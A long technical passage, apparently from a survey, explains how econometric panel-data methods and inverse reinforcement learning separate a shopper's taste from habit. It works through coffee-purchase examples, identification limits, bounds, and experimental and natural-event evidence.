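Even an exact value of α would not reveal a customer's taste. Earlier sections described inertia as a bonus of γ for repeating option 1, but it can also come from two separate costs, one for starting on option 1 and one for giving it up. With coffee, the entry cost might be the effort of getting used to a new flavour, and the exit cost might be the wasted capsules.

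Let u be the customer's taste, meaning how much more she values a week of option 1 than a week of option 0 when she has no switching costs to pay. If she ignores the future, her log-odds of choosing option 1 are u minus the entry cost after a week on option 0, and u plus the exit cost after a week on option 1. It follows that

α = u − entry cost, and γ = entry cost + exit cost.

Aguirregabiria and colleagues derive the same result for firms that decide each year whether to operate in a market. The data determine the sum of the costs of entering and leaving the market, but not each cost separately.

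Suppose α is −1 and γ is 2. The table shows three customers who fit these values.

| Entry cost | Exit cost | Taste u | Option 1 after option 0 | Option 1 after option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

The customer in the first row prefers option 0 but finds option 1 hard to give up, while the customer in the last row prefers option 1 but finds it hard to start. An assistant should treat them differently, but it cannot distinguish them by their choices, however long it observes them. This is a simple case of the ambiguity that IRL researchers describe with reward shaping.

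If neither cost is negative, the taste must lie between α and α + γ, the log-odds of choosing option 1 after a week on option 0 and after a week on option 1. In the table, this range runs from −1 to 1. If a customer chooses option 1 more than half the time whichever option she had last, her taste for it must therefore be positive.

The width of the range is γ, so a preference learner can use the econometricians' estimate of γ. In a two-option model with γ at 0.14, the fixed-effects estimate for cola, uncertainty about costs would change the inferred taste by at most 0.14. With γ at 3.03, as in population 2, it could turn a clear liking for option 1 into an equally clear dislike.

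### What planning ahead adds

For a customer who plans ahead, α also includes the effect of today's choice on her future:

α = u − entry cost + δ × [V(1) − V(0)].

As before, δ is her discount factor and V(s) is the value of entering a week with last week's choice s. Suppose her taste is 0.5, both costs are 1 and δ is 0.9. Let G be V(1) − V(0), the advantage of entering a week with option 1. Subtracting the soft Bellman equation for V(0) from the one for V(1) gives

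G = log{[exp(−1) + exp(0.5 + 0.9G)] / [1 + exp(−0.5 + 0.9G)]}.

The −1 is the exit cost, the 0.5 is her taste, and the −0.5 is her taste minus the entry cost. G appears on both sides, so the analyst solves the equation by repeated substitution. Starting from G = 0, successive substitutions give 0.23, 0.32 and 0.35, and G settles at 0.37. Multiplying G by 0.9 gives a continuation term of 0.33.

Her α is therefore 0.5 − 1 + 0.33 = −0.17. An analyst who knows both costs but assumes she ignores the future would add back the entry cost of 1 and infer a taste of 0.83 instead of 0.5. The next table shows the same calculation for other tastes.

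| True taste | Continuation term | Taste inferred if the analyst ignores planning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 2.78 |

When entry costs are equal, an analyst who ignores planning exaggerates a customer's taste, whichever option she prefers. A customer who likes option 1 expects to want it next week too, and choosing it now saves her from paying the entry cost later. The analyst mistakes this extra reason for a stronger taste.

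An analyst who already knows α and γ can find the correction without solving the equation, because

G = log{[1 + exp(α + γ)] / [1 + exp(α)]} − exit cost.

For this customer, the logarithm is 1.37 and the exit cost is 1, which again gives 0.37. The correction still requires her discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because learning it from choices requires further assumptions or other information. If the analyst knows only that δ is between 0 and 1, her taste could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.83.

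Planning also narrows the range of tastes that the unknown entry cost allows. If the behaviour in the previous subsection (α = −1, γ = 2) came from a customer with a discount factor of 0.9, entry costs of 0, 1 and 2 would imply tastes of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 instead of −1, 0 and 1. A planner weighs a one-off cost against many weeks of coffee, so a small weekly difference in taste can offset it. The ambiguity is no less important to her, because 0.1 a week is worth 1 over her discounted future.

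If neither cost is negative and a customer chooses option 1 more than half the time, whichever option she chose last, then her taste for option 1 is positive for any discount factor.

### Averages over many customers

A grocer who can't learn each customer's α might use averages instead. One useful average is how much a week on option 1, rather than option 0, raises the chance of choosing option 1 the next week. Econometricians call this an average marginal effect. Aguirregabiria and Carro proved that fixed-effects methods can measure it in short panels, contrary to the common view that they could not because the effect depends on the distribution of α.

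For one customer, let p be the chance of choosing option 1 after option 0, and q the chance of choosing it after option 1. The effect of last week's choice is q − p. In the logit model, the odds q / (1 − q) are exp(γ) times the odds p / (1 − p), so

q × (1 − p) = exp(γ) × p × (1 − q).

Subtracting p × (1 − q) from both sides leaves

q − p = [exp(γ) − 1] × p × (1 − q).

The product p × (1 − q) is the chance that a customer switches to the other option and returns the following week, whether they start on option 0 or option 1. The average effect is therefore (exp(γ) − 1) times the share of all customers with history {0|1,0} or {1|0,1}.

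In population 1, exp(γ) − 1 is zero, so the effect is zero. In population 2, exp(γ) − 1 is 19.75 and 3.24 percent of customers have one of the two histories. Multiplying these gives 0.64, the difference between 82 and 18 percent. The grocer needs a starting choice and three later ones to estimate γ.

A similar formula predicts what happens after the grocer puts option 1 in every basket for a week. The share choosing option 1 the next week will be

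P{1|1} + P{0|1,1} + exp(γ) × P{0|1,0},

where P is the share of all customers with each history. The first two terms cover customers whose choice after a week on option 1 is already in the data. The last term fills in the customers who stayed on option 0. If the starting choices in population 1 follow the same probabilities as later ones, the terms are 0.41, 0.045 and 0.045, which add up to one half. An analyst who ignored differences in taste would have predicted 82 percent.

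The formula also works for customers who plan ahead, as long as they don't expect the grocer to do the same thing again. But it gives only the response of the whole population, and the grocer still can't tell which customers would keep option 1 because they like it.

Effects that last several weeks are harder to measure. To find the average effect after n weeks, Aguirregabiria and Carro use customers who alternate between the options for 2n + 1 weeks in a row. In population 2, the effect after two weeks is 0.41, but only about one customer in 950 has a suitable record. With more than two options, their method gives the average chance of repeating each option, but not the average chance of moving from one particular option to another. Dano extends the results for two options to models in which choices before the most recent one also matter.

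Their simulations show why γ is not enough on its own. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a γ of 1, a starting choice and three later choices, and varied the distribution of α. The table compares the true average effect with each method's average estimate.

| Distribution of α | True effect | Fixed effects | Two-type model | Everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 0.231 | 0.234 | not reported | 0.231 |
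| Two types | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.321 |
| Mixture of two bell curves | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.212 | 0.665 |

The same γ produces an effect about half as large when tastes vary widely, because last week's choice hardly affects people with strong tastes. In the last row, the two-type model gives almost twice the true effect. When there really are two types, it does better than the fixed-effects model because its estimates vary less from sample to sample (a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.05).

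Other averages are harder to determine from the data. In *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, Dobronyi, Gu and colleagues (2021) show that the data depend on the distribution of α only through the averages of the 2T functions of α that make up the probabilities of all the histories, where T is the number of later choices. If the data determine γ and all of these averages, they also determine any weighted sum of the averages. The effect of last week's choice is one such sum when T is 3. For many other quantities, the data give only upper and lower bounds.

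The average effect of a price change is an example. Suppose customers have no inertia and the grocer observes one choice from each customer in each of two weeks. The effect of a small price change on a customer who buys option 1 with probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p). If the price is the same in both weeks, this product is her chance of buying option 1 in week 1 and not in week 2, so the grocer can estimate its average from the share of customers who do this. If the price changes, the grocer observes only the average of one week's p multiplied by the other week's 1 − p. The grocer can still learn how price affects the log-odds, but can generally only bound its average effect on purchases.

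The full distribution of α cannot be recovered from short panels. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that a continuous distribution has infinitely many unknowns, whereas the number of possible choice histories is finite. Suppose the grocer knows that customers have no inertia and observes three choices from each. In one population, half of the customers choose option 1 with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. In another, just over 30 percent choose either option with probability 0.5, and the rest are split equally between choosing option 1 with probability 0.98 and with probability 0.02. Each sequence of three choices has the same frequency in both populations. For example, 36.5 percent of customers in each population choose option 1 all three times.

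The grocer therefore can't tell whether nearly a third of customers would be just as happy with the cheaper coffee, or none would. Observing a fourth choice would separate these two populations, but other pairs of populations would still be indistinguishable. Bounds tighten as records get longer. Aguirregabiria and Carro report that in numerical examples by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, bounds on average effects in logit-type models narrowed quickly with each additional period.

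### One long record

A preference learner does best with a customer who has a long record, constant tastes and regular switches. The grocer can then estimate her α and γ from her record alone, without assuming that inertia is equally strong in everyone.

The method is to count. Suppose she chooses option 1 in 27 percent of the weeks that follow option 0 and in 73 percent of the weeks that follow option 1. Then

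α = log(0.27 / 0.73) = −1, and

γ = log(0.73 / 0.27) − log(0.27 / 0.73) = 2.

With a year of weekly choices, she would have about 26 choices that follow each option. The 95 percent confidence intervals would run from about −1.9 to −0.1 for α and from 0.8 to 3.2 for γ. Ten years of choices would narrow them to −1.3 to −0.7 for α and 1.6 to 2.4 for γ, but few people's taste in coffee stays constant for that long.

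The number of switches matters more than the length of the record. If a customer's log-odds of repeating option 1 are 6, she leaves it about once every 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. Until she does, the record has no weeks that follow a choice of option 0, so the grocer can't estimate α separately from γ.

Even an endless record of regular switches lets the learner determine only α and γ. The customer with 27 and 73 percent is the same one as in the table of entry and exit costs. If she ignores the future, her taste could therefore still be −1, 0 or 1.

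### Predictions that do not depend on the unknown taste

Van der Laan and colleagues show that every reward that fits a customer's behaviour gives the same prediction of how she would behave if some options were no longer available, or if her choices became more or less random. Both results require her discount factor, and the way her choices lead to next week's state, to stay the same.

The final table applies this to a customer with α = −1, γ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. Its columns show the three ways of dividing her switching costs.

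| | Entry cost 0, exit cost 2 | Entry cost 1, exit cost 1 | Entry cost 2, exit cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste per week | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Repeats option 1 if only current buyers can have it | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Chooses option 1 after option 0 if a permanent discount adds 1 to its value | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Chooses option 1 after option 0 if the entry cost disappears | 27% | 39% | 52% |
| Gain from staying on option 1 instead of moving to option 0 for good (δ = 0.9) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
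| The same gain with δ = 0.99 | −8 | 1 | 10 |

In the second row, the grocer stops selling option 1 to anyone who did not have it last week. A customer who switches away from it can no longer go back, so she repeats it 89 percent of the time instead of 73 percent. The prediction does not depend on her taste.

The discount in the third row changes every candidate reward by the same known amount, so the predictions still match. Removing the entry cost changes each reward by a different amount, because the size of that cost can't be determined from the data. A grocer therefore can't predict from past purchases alone what will happen if it sends out free samples to make a new coffee easier to try.

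The fifth row shows that if the customer has option 1 now, keeping her on it is better for her than moving her permanently to option 0. The assistant can calculate how much better without knowing her taste. The answer is the same in each column because the comparison includes the exit cost she would pay.

This holds only if the assistant weighs her future as she does. Suppose the designers think people care too little about their future, and give the assistant a discount factor of 0.99. The small weekly difference in taste now counts for much more than the one-off cost of switching. Depending on how her costs divide, moving her to option 0 would make her better off by 8 or worse off by as much as 10, and we can't tell which from her purchases.

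## What if tastes drift, inertia varies or the logit form is wrong?

The calculations so far assumed that customers choose by the logit formula, that each customer's tastes stay constant, and that all customers have the same inertia. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and a method that works under them may give misleading results when they fail.

### What the logit form contributes

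Let p be a customer's chance of choosing option 1 after a week on option 0, and q her chance after a week on option 1. Whatever formula produces p and q, she has history A = {0|0,1,1} with probability (1 − p) × p × q and history B = {0|1,0,1} with probability p × (1 − q) × p. The ratio is

P(A) / P(B) = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)],

which is her odds of option 1 after option 1, divided by her odds after option 0. Without inertia, p equals q and the ratio is 1. So if each customer's p and q stay constant, a difference between the numbers of A and B shows that past choices matter, even if the logit is wrong.

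The logit is needed to measure how much they matter, because it makes the ratio the same for every taste. The ratio varies with taste in a probit, which assumes that the chance influences on a choice follow a normal distribution. That distribution has thinner tails than the logistic distribution behind the logit. The table shows four probit customers with an inertia parameter γ of 1.

| Taste α | Option 1 after option 0 | Option 1 after option 1 | Ratio of A to B |
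|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 17.2 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 8.1 |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 8.1 |

The same inertia now gives different ratios, so the analyst can't convert the observed ratio into γ without knowing the mix of tastes.

Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, proved that this is a general problem. He considered customers without inertia who choose twice, with some change in between, such as a promotion in week 2. Only customers who buy option 1 exactly once are informative. The chance that a customer buys it only in week 2, divided by the chance that she buys it only in week 1, equals her odds of buying it in week 2 divided by her odds in week 1. Taste cancels out of this ratio only if the promotion multiplies the odds by the same factor however much a customer likes option 1, and only the logistic distribution has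 this property.

Chamberlain showed that with any known distribution other than the logistic, two choices per person can't determine the effects of prices when those effects lie in some range and prices vary only within limits. If prices can vary without limit, the data generally do determine the effects, but no estimator's error shrinks at the usual rate as the number of people grows.

His theorem does not cover models in which past choices matter, but Honoré and de Paula take it to suggest that the same limit on precision applies there (*Identification in Simple Binary Outcome Panel Data Models*). Johnson (2004) gives a broader condition in *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Fixed Effects*. Under fairly general assumptions, the data determine the common parameters only if the probabilities of the histories satisfy the same linear equation at every value of the fixed effect.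 The weights in Honoré and Weidner's moment conditions are the coefficients of such an equation.

A few other distributions also work. In *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models with Three or More Periods*, Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2020) found a family of distributions, including the logistic, that work for people who make at least three choices. *New possibilities in identification of binary choice models with fixed effects* (2022) gives an example in which the log-odds follow the curve 2t + sin(t). But the analyst still has to know the exact curve in advance.

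IRL researchers usually adopt the softmax (logit) rule because it is convenient or follows from maximising entropy. If they fit one reward to everybody, a slightly different rule would often give similar predictions. A fixed-effects method depends much more on softmax, because people's tastes would not cancel out without it.

### Bounds when the distribution is not logistic

An analyst who prefers a probit can still find which values of γ are consistent with the data. For each candidate value, the analyst checks whether some distribution of tastes would reproduce the observed frequencies of all the histories. The values that pass form the identified set.

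In population 2, everyone repeats last week's choice with probability 0.82, and A is 20.75 times as common as B. In a probit, a γ above 1.83 would push this ratio above 20.75 for every possible taste, so the analyst can rule out such values. The analyst can also rule out a very small γ, because it could produce a ratio of 20.75 only among customers with extreme tastes, who would switch less often than this population does.

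Honoré and Tamer (2006), in *Bounds on Parameters in Panel Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, calculated identified sets for models of this kind, including the probit. They found that the data often fail to determine a single value, but that the set is very small in many cases, so the failure may matter little in practice. The sets may be small because, as in the table of probit customers, the people with the most extreme ratios rarely produce either history. An equal mix of those four customers would have a ratio of 6.1, not far from the minimum of 5.0.

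Other methods leave the distribution unknown. Honoré and de Paula describe Aristodemou's, which uses price changes. Suppose the grocer randomly varies its discount on option 1 among customers who start on option 0. When the discount is $2 larger in week 1 than in week 2, 60 percent buy option 1 and then return to option 0. When the discount is $1 larger in week 2 than in week 1, 50 percent stay on option 0 and then buy option 1.

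Let D be the change in the chance influences on a customer from week 1 to week 2, with both D and γ measured in dollars. Her taste is the same in both weeks, so it cancels out. Anyone who buys option 1 and then leaves must have a D below 2 − γ, so at least 60 percent of customers have a D below 2 − γ. Anyone who waits and then buys must have a D of at least −1, so at most half of customers have a D below −1. If γ were $3 or more, at least 60 percent would have a D below −1, which is a contradiction. Inertia is therefore worth less than a $3 discount.

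This argument works only if price changes are large enough to make most customers switch, because the two percentages must add up to more than 100. Khan, Ponomareva and Tamer (2021), in *Identification of Dynamic Binary Response Models*, derive bounds under weak assumptions that also allow for general changes over time, such as the heatwave that the matching method could not handle. *Identification in Nonlinear Dynamic Panel* (2024) also allows chance influences in different weeks to depend on one another.

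### Dropping the formula altogether

Alexander Torgovitsky went further in 2019 with a model that has no taste parameter, inertia parameter or formula for choice. Each week, a customer has two potential choices, the one she would make if she had chosen option 0 the week before and the one she would make if she had chosen option 1. She has inertia that week if she would repeat the previous week's option, whichever it was. But the analyst can see only one of the two potential choices, because the customer had only one of the options the week before.

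Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, extended the model to several brands. They proved that without further assumptions, the identified set for the share of customers with inertia always includes zero, because everyone who repeated a choice might have chosen the same thing that week whatever they had chosen last. With two options, the upper limit is the share of customers who repeat their last choice, since a customer who has just switched cannot have inertia that week. The set therefore runs from 0 to 82 percent for both population 1 and population 2. If the same chance influences would have applied whichever option a customer had chosen last, the true figure is 0 in population 1 and 64 percent in population 2.

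Comparing A with B does better only because it assumes that a customer's p and q stay constant. In Torgovitsky's model, her inclinations can change every week, so she can happen to favour option 1 in the two weeks when she buys it.

Kong and colleagues narrowed the bounds with several assumptions.

- Last week's prices affect this week's choice only through what the customer bought last week. Suppose two groups face the same prices today, but one had a discount on option 1 last week, and 60 percent of that group buy it today, compared with 45 percent of the other. If nobody deliberately seeks variety, at least 15 percent of customers must have inertia. Economists call last week's price an instrument.
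- The mix of potential choices in the population stays the same over time. This allows individuals to change, but rules out a general trend, such as customers gradually learning about a new brand.
- People who bought a brand last time are at least as inclined as others to buy it now, whatever they had last. This attributes some of the repetition to taste, so it lowers the upper bound.

They applied these assumptions to American households' purchases in eight product categories between 2004 and 2007, comparing the leading brand with all others. Using only last week's prices, they found inertia significantly above zero in every category, and it accounted for at least 15 percent of choices in five of them. With all three assumptions, the bounds for the categories lay between 10.8 and 72.2 percent.

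The next table covers people who had just bought the leading brand twice in a row. It gives the estimated share who would have chosen differently the second time if their first purchase had been another brand. The last column uses only purchases made while a rival brand was on display in the shop, when an alternative would have been easy to notice.

| Category | Lower bound | Upper bound | Lower bound with a rival on display |
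|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 21% | 86% | 14% |
| Deodorant | 19% | 93% | 8% |
| Mayonnaise | 10% | 84% | 0% |
| Margarine | 13% | 65% | 5% |
| Peanut butter | 14% | 73% | 20% |
| Spaghetti sauce | 18% | 59% | 22% |
| Toothbrushes | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| Yogurt | 23% | 78% | 12% |

Between a fifth and six-sevenths of repeat coffee purchases depend on the previous purchase. This is strong evidence that habit exists, but it gives an assistant little idea of how to treat a particular customer. Kong and colleagues also note that their bounds can't predict the effects of a new policy.

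The assumptions may fail. For example, last week's discount could affect this week's choice in another way if customers stocked up. Kong and colleagues could test some combinations of assumptions by checking whether any set of potential choices fits both the assumptions and the data. Most combinations passed, but for toothbrushes they rejected all except the assumption about last week's prices. When they added the assumption that nobody seeks variety, usually no set of potential choices fitted, so they left that assumption out of their main results.

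The bounds can also be used to check parametric models. A model that gave every household the same tastes and inertia put the share of choices due to inertia above the upper bound in all eight categories. When Kong and colleagues let households differ, the estimate fell within the bounds in every category except toothbrushes. The bounds therefore show the error from ignoring differences in taste without assuming a logit.

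Their lower bounds are higher than the soft drink estimates of Dano and colleagues would suggest. The largest of those estimates, a γ of 0.29, could change at most 7 percent of choices in a two-option logit. As with margarine, studying brands instead of broad categories probably explains part of the difference.

Kong and colleagues also used prices to estimate the discount factor, which earlier calculations had to take as known. In their model, a rival brand's price does not affect how much a customer enjoys her own brand today, so if it changes her odds of buying her own brand rather than nothing, it must do so through her expectations about the future. Seven of the eight weekly discount factors differed significantly from zero, which is evidence that people plan ahead. But the estimates ranged from 0.36 to nearly 1 and depended on the rest of the model. For yogurt, the estimate was 0.96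 with an unrestricted reward and 0.38 with a standard linear one.

### When some people are more habitual than others

If inertia varies between people, each person has her own ratio of A to B. The population ratio is an average of these, weighted by each person's chance of producing history B. People with strong inertia get little weight because they rarely produce B, which requires leaving option 1 after a single week.

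Suppose half of all customers have no inertia and choose each option with probability 0.5 every week, while the other half behave like population 2, with a γ of 3.03. Among customers who start on option 0, history A has an average probability of 0.123 and history B of 0.065. The ratio is 1.88, so the fixed-effects estimate of γ is only 0.63, although the average γ is 1.52. Similarly, a minority of soft-drink households may be very habitual without having much effect on the estimates.

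To cancel γ as a second fixed effect, the analyst would have to compare histories that share the sufficient statistic for both p and q, which consists of the starting choice and the number of times each option follows each option. Such histories are equally likely for everyone, so the analyst can learn nothing about inertia by comparing them. Honoré and de Paula point out that the analyst can still learn the effect of the choice before last from this comparison, if that effect is the same for everyone and each person makes four choices after two starting ones.

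Martin Browning and Jesus Carro have studied models with this much variation, including in *Dynamic binary outcome models with maximal heterogeneity*. A small example shows why short records are not enough. Suppose option 1 is a new coffee, so every customer starts on option 0. After a week on option 0, every customer has a 30 percent chance of choosing the new coffee. Customers differ only in how likely they are to choose it again the next week.

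| | Chance of repeating option 1 | Share of customers with no inertia | Average γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 3 | 30% for half, 70% for half | 50% | 0.85 |
| Population 4 | 40% for four-fifths, 90% for one-fifth | 0% | 0.96 |

With three later choices, the frequencies of the histories depend only on the average of q and the average of its square. These are 0.5 and 0.29 in both populations, so each of the eight histories is as common in one population as in the other. Even with unlimited customers, the grocer can't tell whether half of them have no habit or all of them have some. A fourth choice would distinguish these two populations, because the frequencies would then also depend on the average cube of q, but other pairs of populations would still match.

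Counting each customer's choices still works for customers who have long records and switch regularly, however much inertia varies between them, but only if each customer's own tastes and inertia stay the same over time.

### When tastes change over time

People's tastes change even when nothing they bought caused it. Heckman's fourth urn, whose contents change at random, is a model of this. Slow drift and inertia both make similar choices cluster in time.

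Suppose customers have no inertia, and at any moment half of them choose option 1 with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, as in population 1. But each week, every customer has a 5 percent chance of moving to the other group. A randomly chosen customer starts with option 0 and then continues as in history A with probability 0.0253, and as in history B with probability 0.0109. The ratio is 2.32, so the estimate of γ is 0.84 instead of 0.

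Most of this comes from the few customers whose tastes changed at the right time. A customer with steady tastes rarely produces either history, because both require her to choose her less preferred option twice. But a customer who goes from disliking option 1 to liking it between the first and second later choices would be expected to produce history A. Even if tastes change only once every 100 weeks on average, the estimate is 0.31, slightly more than the largest soft drink estimate. Modest drift in household tastes could therefore produce as much apparent inertia as Dano and colleagues found.

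Longer records make this worse. If tastes change with a 5 percent chance each week, a customer observed for decades would choose option 1 in 79 percent of the weeks after option 1 and 21 percent of the weeks after option 0. An analyst who estimated her γ from these frequencies would get 2.6. She behaves like a mixture of both groups, so giving her a separate intercept does not remove the pooling error as intended. Estimating individual tastes requires long records, but tastes have more time to change during them.

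The earlier check of the model, which compares {0|1,0,0} with {0|0,1,0}, would not detect this kind of drift. The two records would still be equally common, because each is the other in reverse and the drift looks the same in both directions. Records with four choices after the initial one allow a better check. The records {0|0,1,0,1} and {0|1,0,0,1} contain the same switches and repetitions in a different order, so they should be equally common if only the last choice matters, but 5 percent drift makes the first 21 percent more common. Such a difference would show that something is wrong with the model, but the cause could be an effect of older choices rather than drift.

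Heckman found signs of drift in his data on married women. If the unmeasured influences on a woman's employment consisted of a permanent part and unrelated yearly shocks, their correlation would be the same over two years as over one. For the older group, he estimated correlations of 0.915 and 0.918 between successive years and 0.854 over two years. The two-year figure is close to 0.84, the product of the two one-year figures, as would be expected if each year's influences depended only on the previous year's and a new shock (a first-order Markov process).

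The evidence is suggestive, but three years of data on 198 women are too limited to establish much about the exact pattern. When Heckman tested the Markov model against a more flexible one, the test statistic was 5.25, just below the 5.99 threshold for rejecting it. His estimate of the effect of recent work rose from 0.14 to 0.27 when he imposed the Markov pattern. He could estimate drift and state dependence together only because he assumed that the unmeasured influences were normally distributed.

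Researchers can use last week's prices to detect inertia even when tastes drift. A temporary discount last week changed what people bought but not what they like, so if it still affects their choices after it has ended, the purchase itself must have had an effect. Experiments use the same idea.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A customer's behaviour may also change because she is learning what she likes. If she tries option 1, enjoys it and buys it again, her first purchase caused the second, so this is true state dependence by Heckman's definition. But she bought it again because she enjoyed it, not out of habit, and an assistant that treated her new preference as inertia would be wrong.

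Abdel Sadek and colleagues model someone who is learning in this way. Her reward stays constant and only her knowledge of it improves. They find that what an observer can infer from her depends on how she learns.

They first consider a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not choosing the best option from the start, and her average regret per week shrinks towards zero. Simply predicting that she likes best whatever she chose last works well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant that follows this rule misses at most 1 more in total than she did. If she missed 10 units over two years of shopping, the assistant would miss no more than 11.

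The no-regret assumption excludes customers who, out of habit, keep buying a coffee they like less than another, because they forgo the same amount of utility every week. The assumption therefore doesn't justify copying a customer's last order when habit may explain that order.

Learning how much a person prefers one option is impossible in general, even for a no-regret learner. The proof uses a person who always makes the same choice, like the woman who orders the same coffee every week. Her behaviour is optimal whether she strongly prefers that coffee or likes all coffees equally. Whatever the observer predicts, the total error grows in proportion to the number of weeks in at least one of these two cases.

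The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax rule, using her current estimates of the rewards. She sometimes picks options she likes less, and how often she does so reveals how much less she likes them. The observer can fix the sum of the rewards across options and then convert the proportions of her choices into rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if her own estimates improve fast enough.

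The error in the estimate may shrink slowly. Suppose a new customer tries two coffees equally often for ten weeks and then chooses her favourite 90 percent of the time. Her true taste for it is 2.20 in log-odds. Counting all her choices gives an estimate of about 0.85 after 20 weeks, 1.54 after a year and 2.04 after five years, because the first ten weeks look like a weak preference. The guarantee also becomes looser when she rarely chooses one of the options.

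When a customer has habits, the state must include last week's choice, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the guarantee to this case. The observer then learns the total value of each action, including its effect on the future. This is the same information as the customer's α and γ, so it still does not separate her taste from the cost of starting on an option. Their measure of error also gives less weight to states she seldom visits, and excludes a state until she has tried every option in it. If she almost never leaves option 1, the error can be small even if the observer knows very little about what she would choose after a week on option 0.

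Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how much more an observer could learn by influencing the person's choices instead of only watching them.

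## Which experiments and natural events separate habit from taste?

A grocer can measure inertia more directly by changing what customers receive than by comparing their histories in old records. Suppose that for one week it delivers option 1 to a random half of its customers and option 0 to the rest, whatever they ordered. The next week, everyone chooses freely again. Apart from chance, the two halves have the same mix of tastes, so any difference between their next choices comes from what they received.

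As before, let p be a customer's chance of choosing option 1 after option 0, and q her chance after option 1. The share choosing option 1 is the average of q in the first half and the average of p in the second. The difference is the average effect of last week's choice. In population 1, both shares are 50 percent, so the difference is zero. In population 2, the shares are 82 and 18 percent, a difference of 64 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the logit formula, and it also works if inertia varies between people or tastes drift, because these affect both halves alike.

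The experiment needs fewer assumptions than the fixed-effects method, but not fewer customers. With 1,000 customers from population 1, its 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 6 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The fixed-effects method estimates this average effect with almost the same precision when each customer makes three later choices.

Few shops would send half their customers the wrong coffee, so researchers have looked for events that come close to this ideal.

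### Temporary discounts

A temporary discount is a milder version of the experiment, because it changes what people buy but not what they like.

*State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) applied this idea to purchase records collected by the research company AC Nielsen in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. The study covered 355 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 429 that bought margarine. When households bought an orange juice other than their favourite, they did so at a temporary discount nearly 60 percent of the time. Households that had bought Minute Maid at a discount bought it again 74 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent of purchases overall. For Tropicana, the figures were 83 and 57 percent.

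That comparison alone proves little, because people who buy a brand at a discount tend to like it more than other people do. Suppose the grocer discounts option 1 for population 1, which has no inertia, and the discount adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing that option. About 81 percent of those who buy it that week belong to the half that likes it. The following week, 74 percent of those buyers choose it again at full price, compared with 50 percent of all customers.

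Dubé and colleagues fitted a logit model in which each household has its own brand tastes, price sensitivity and inertia. They described the spread of these values across households with a mixture of five bell curves, because a single curve cannot represent a brand that one group loves and another finds ordinary. Adding inertia to the orange juice model raised the log marginal likelihood, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, from −4,528 to −4,434, a large improvement. Using ten curves instead of five did not improve the fit further.

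They then shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips, which leaves lasting tastes intact but removes any effect of the previous purchase. If the inertia term had only been compensating for a poor model of tastes, it would have improved the fit to the shuffled data as well, but it did not.

Drifting tastes would also pass this test, because shuffling breaks up the drift too. To check for drift, Dubé and colleagues removed inertia from the model and added the prices at the previous purchase. Old prices should not matter if only tastes persist, but adding them improved the fit by more than 50 points for margarine and more than 100 for orange juice. Kong and colleagues later used last week's prices for the same reason. Dubé and colleagues acknowledge that old prices may affect what shoppers expect to pay in future, which weakens the test.

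They also compared inertia after discounted and full-price purchases. If inertia came from shoppers' tastes drifting towards a brand, it should be weaker after a discount, because some shoppers buy a discounted brand only for its price. Inertia was about equally strong after both kinds of purchase for orange juice and slightly weaker after a discount for margarine, so drifting tastes are unlikely to explain most of it.

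Shoppers might still repeat a purchase because looking at alternatives takes effort. Dubé and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Hoyer in which shoppers took an average of 13 seconds to choose after entering the aisle, and only 11 percent examined more than one product. A display makes a product easier to find, so it should weaken inertia caused by search effort. The orange juice data contain many such displays. Dubé and colleagues concluded that search effort may contribute to inertia but is not the main cause.

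They also found little evidence that the households were still learning which brands they liked. Unlike inertia, which can continue indefinitely, learning should fade with experience. The finding is unsurprising for familiar brands of juice and margarine, but it might not hold for a newly launched coffee.

The tests are better evidence that inertia exists than of how strong it is. Simonov and colleagues' estimates of the average inertia parameter ranged from 0.67 to 3.10 in what appear to be the same margarine records, depending on how they treated the first purchase.

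### People with the same options but different pasts

Another approach is to compare two similar groups who face the same options today but faced different ones last year. Handel did this in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), using employees of a large firm that changed its health insurance options, and summarised the comparison in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). One group joined the firm in the year that premiums for comprehensive insurance rose. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of its members already had comprehensive insurance, which remained their default. Each group had about 1,500 people, and their demographics were almost identical.

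At the new premiums, new arrivals were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance than people who had already chosen a plan the year before. If past choices had no effect, the two groups should have divided between the plans in the same way. Handel compared everyone in each group, including those who had turned comprehensive insurance down the year before. Comparing the new arrivals only with people already in the comprehensive plan would have mixed the effect of inertia with a taste for generous cover.

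The earlier arrivals' extra year at the firm could affect the comparison, because they might have learned more about their health or the plans. The comparison also can't show why people stayed. Employees with a default plan keep it by doing nothing, so the gap includes those who never looked at the new premiums.

Handel estimated that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by failing to move to their best plan. This estimate depends on the difference between the groups and on his model of inertia, which also includes each person's health risk and attitude to risk.

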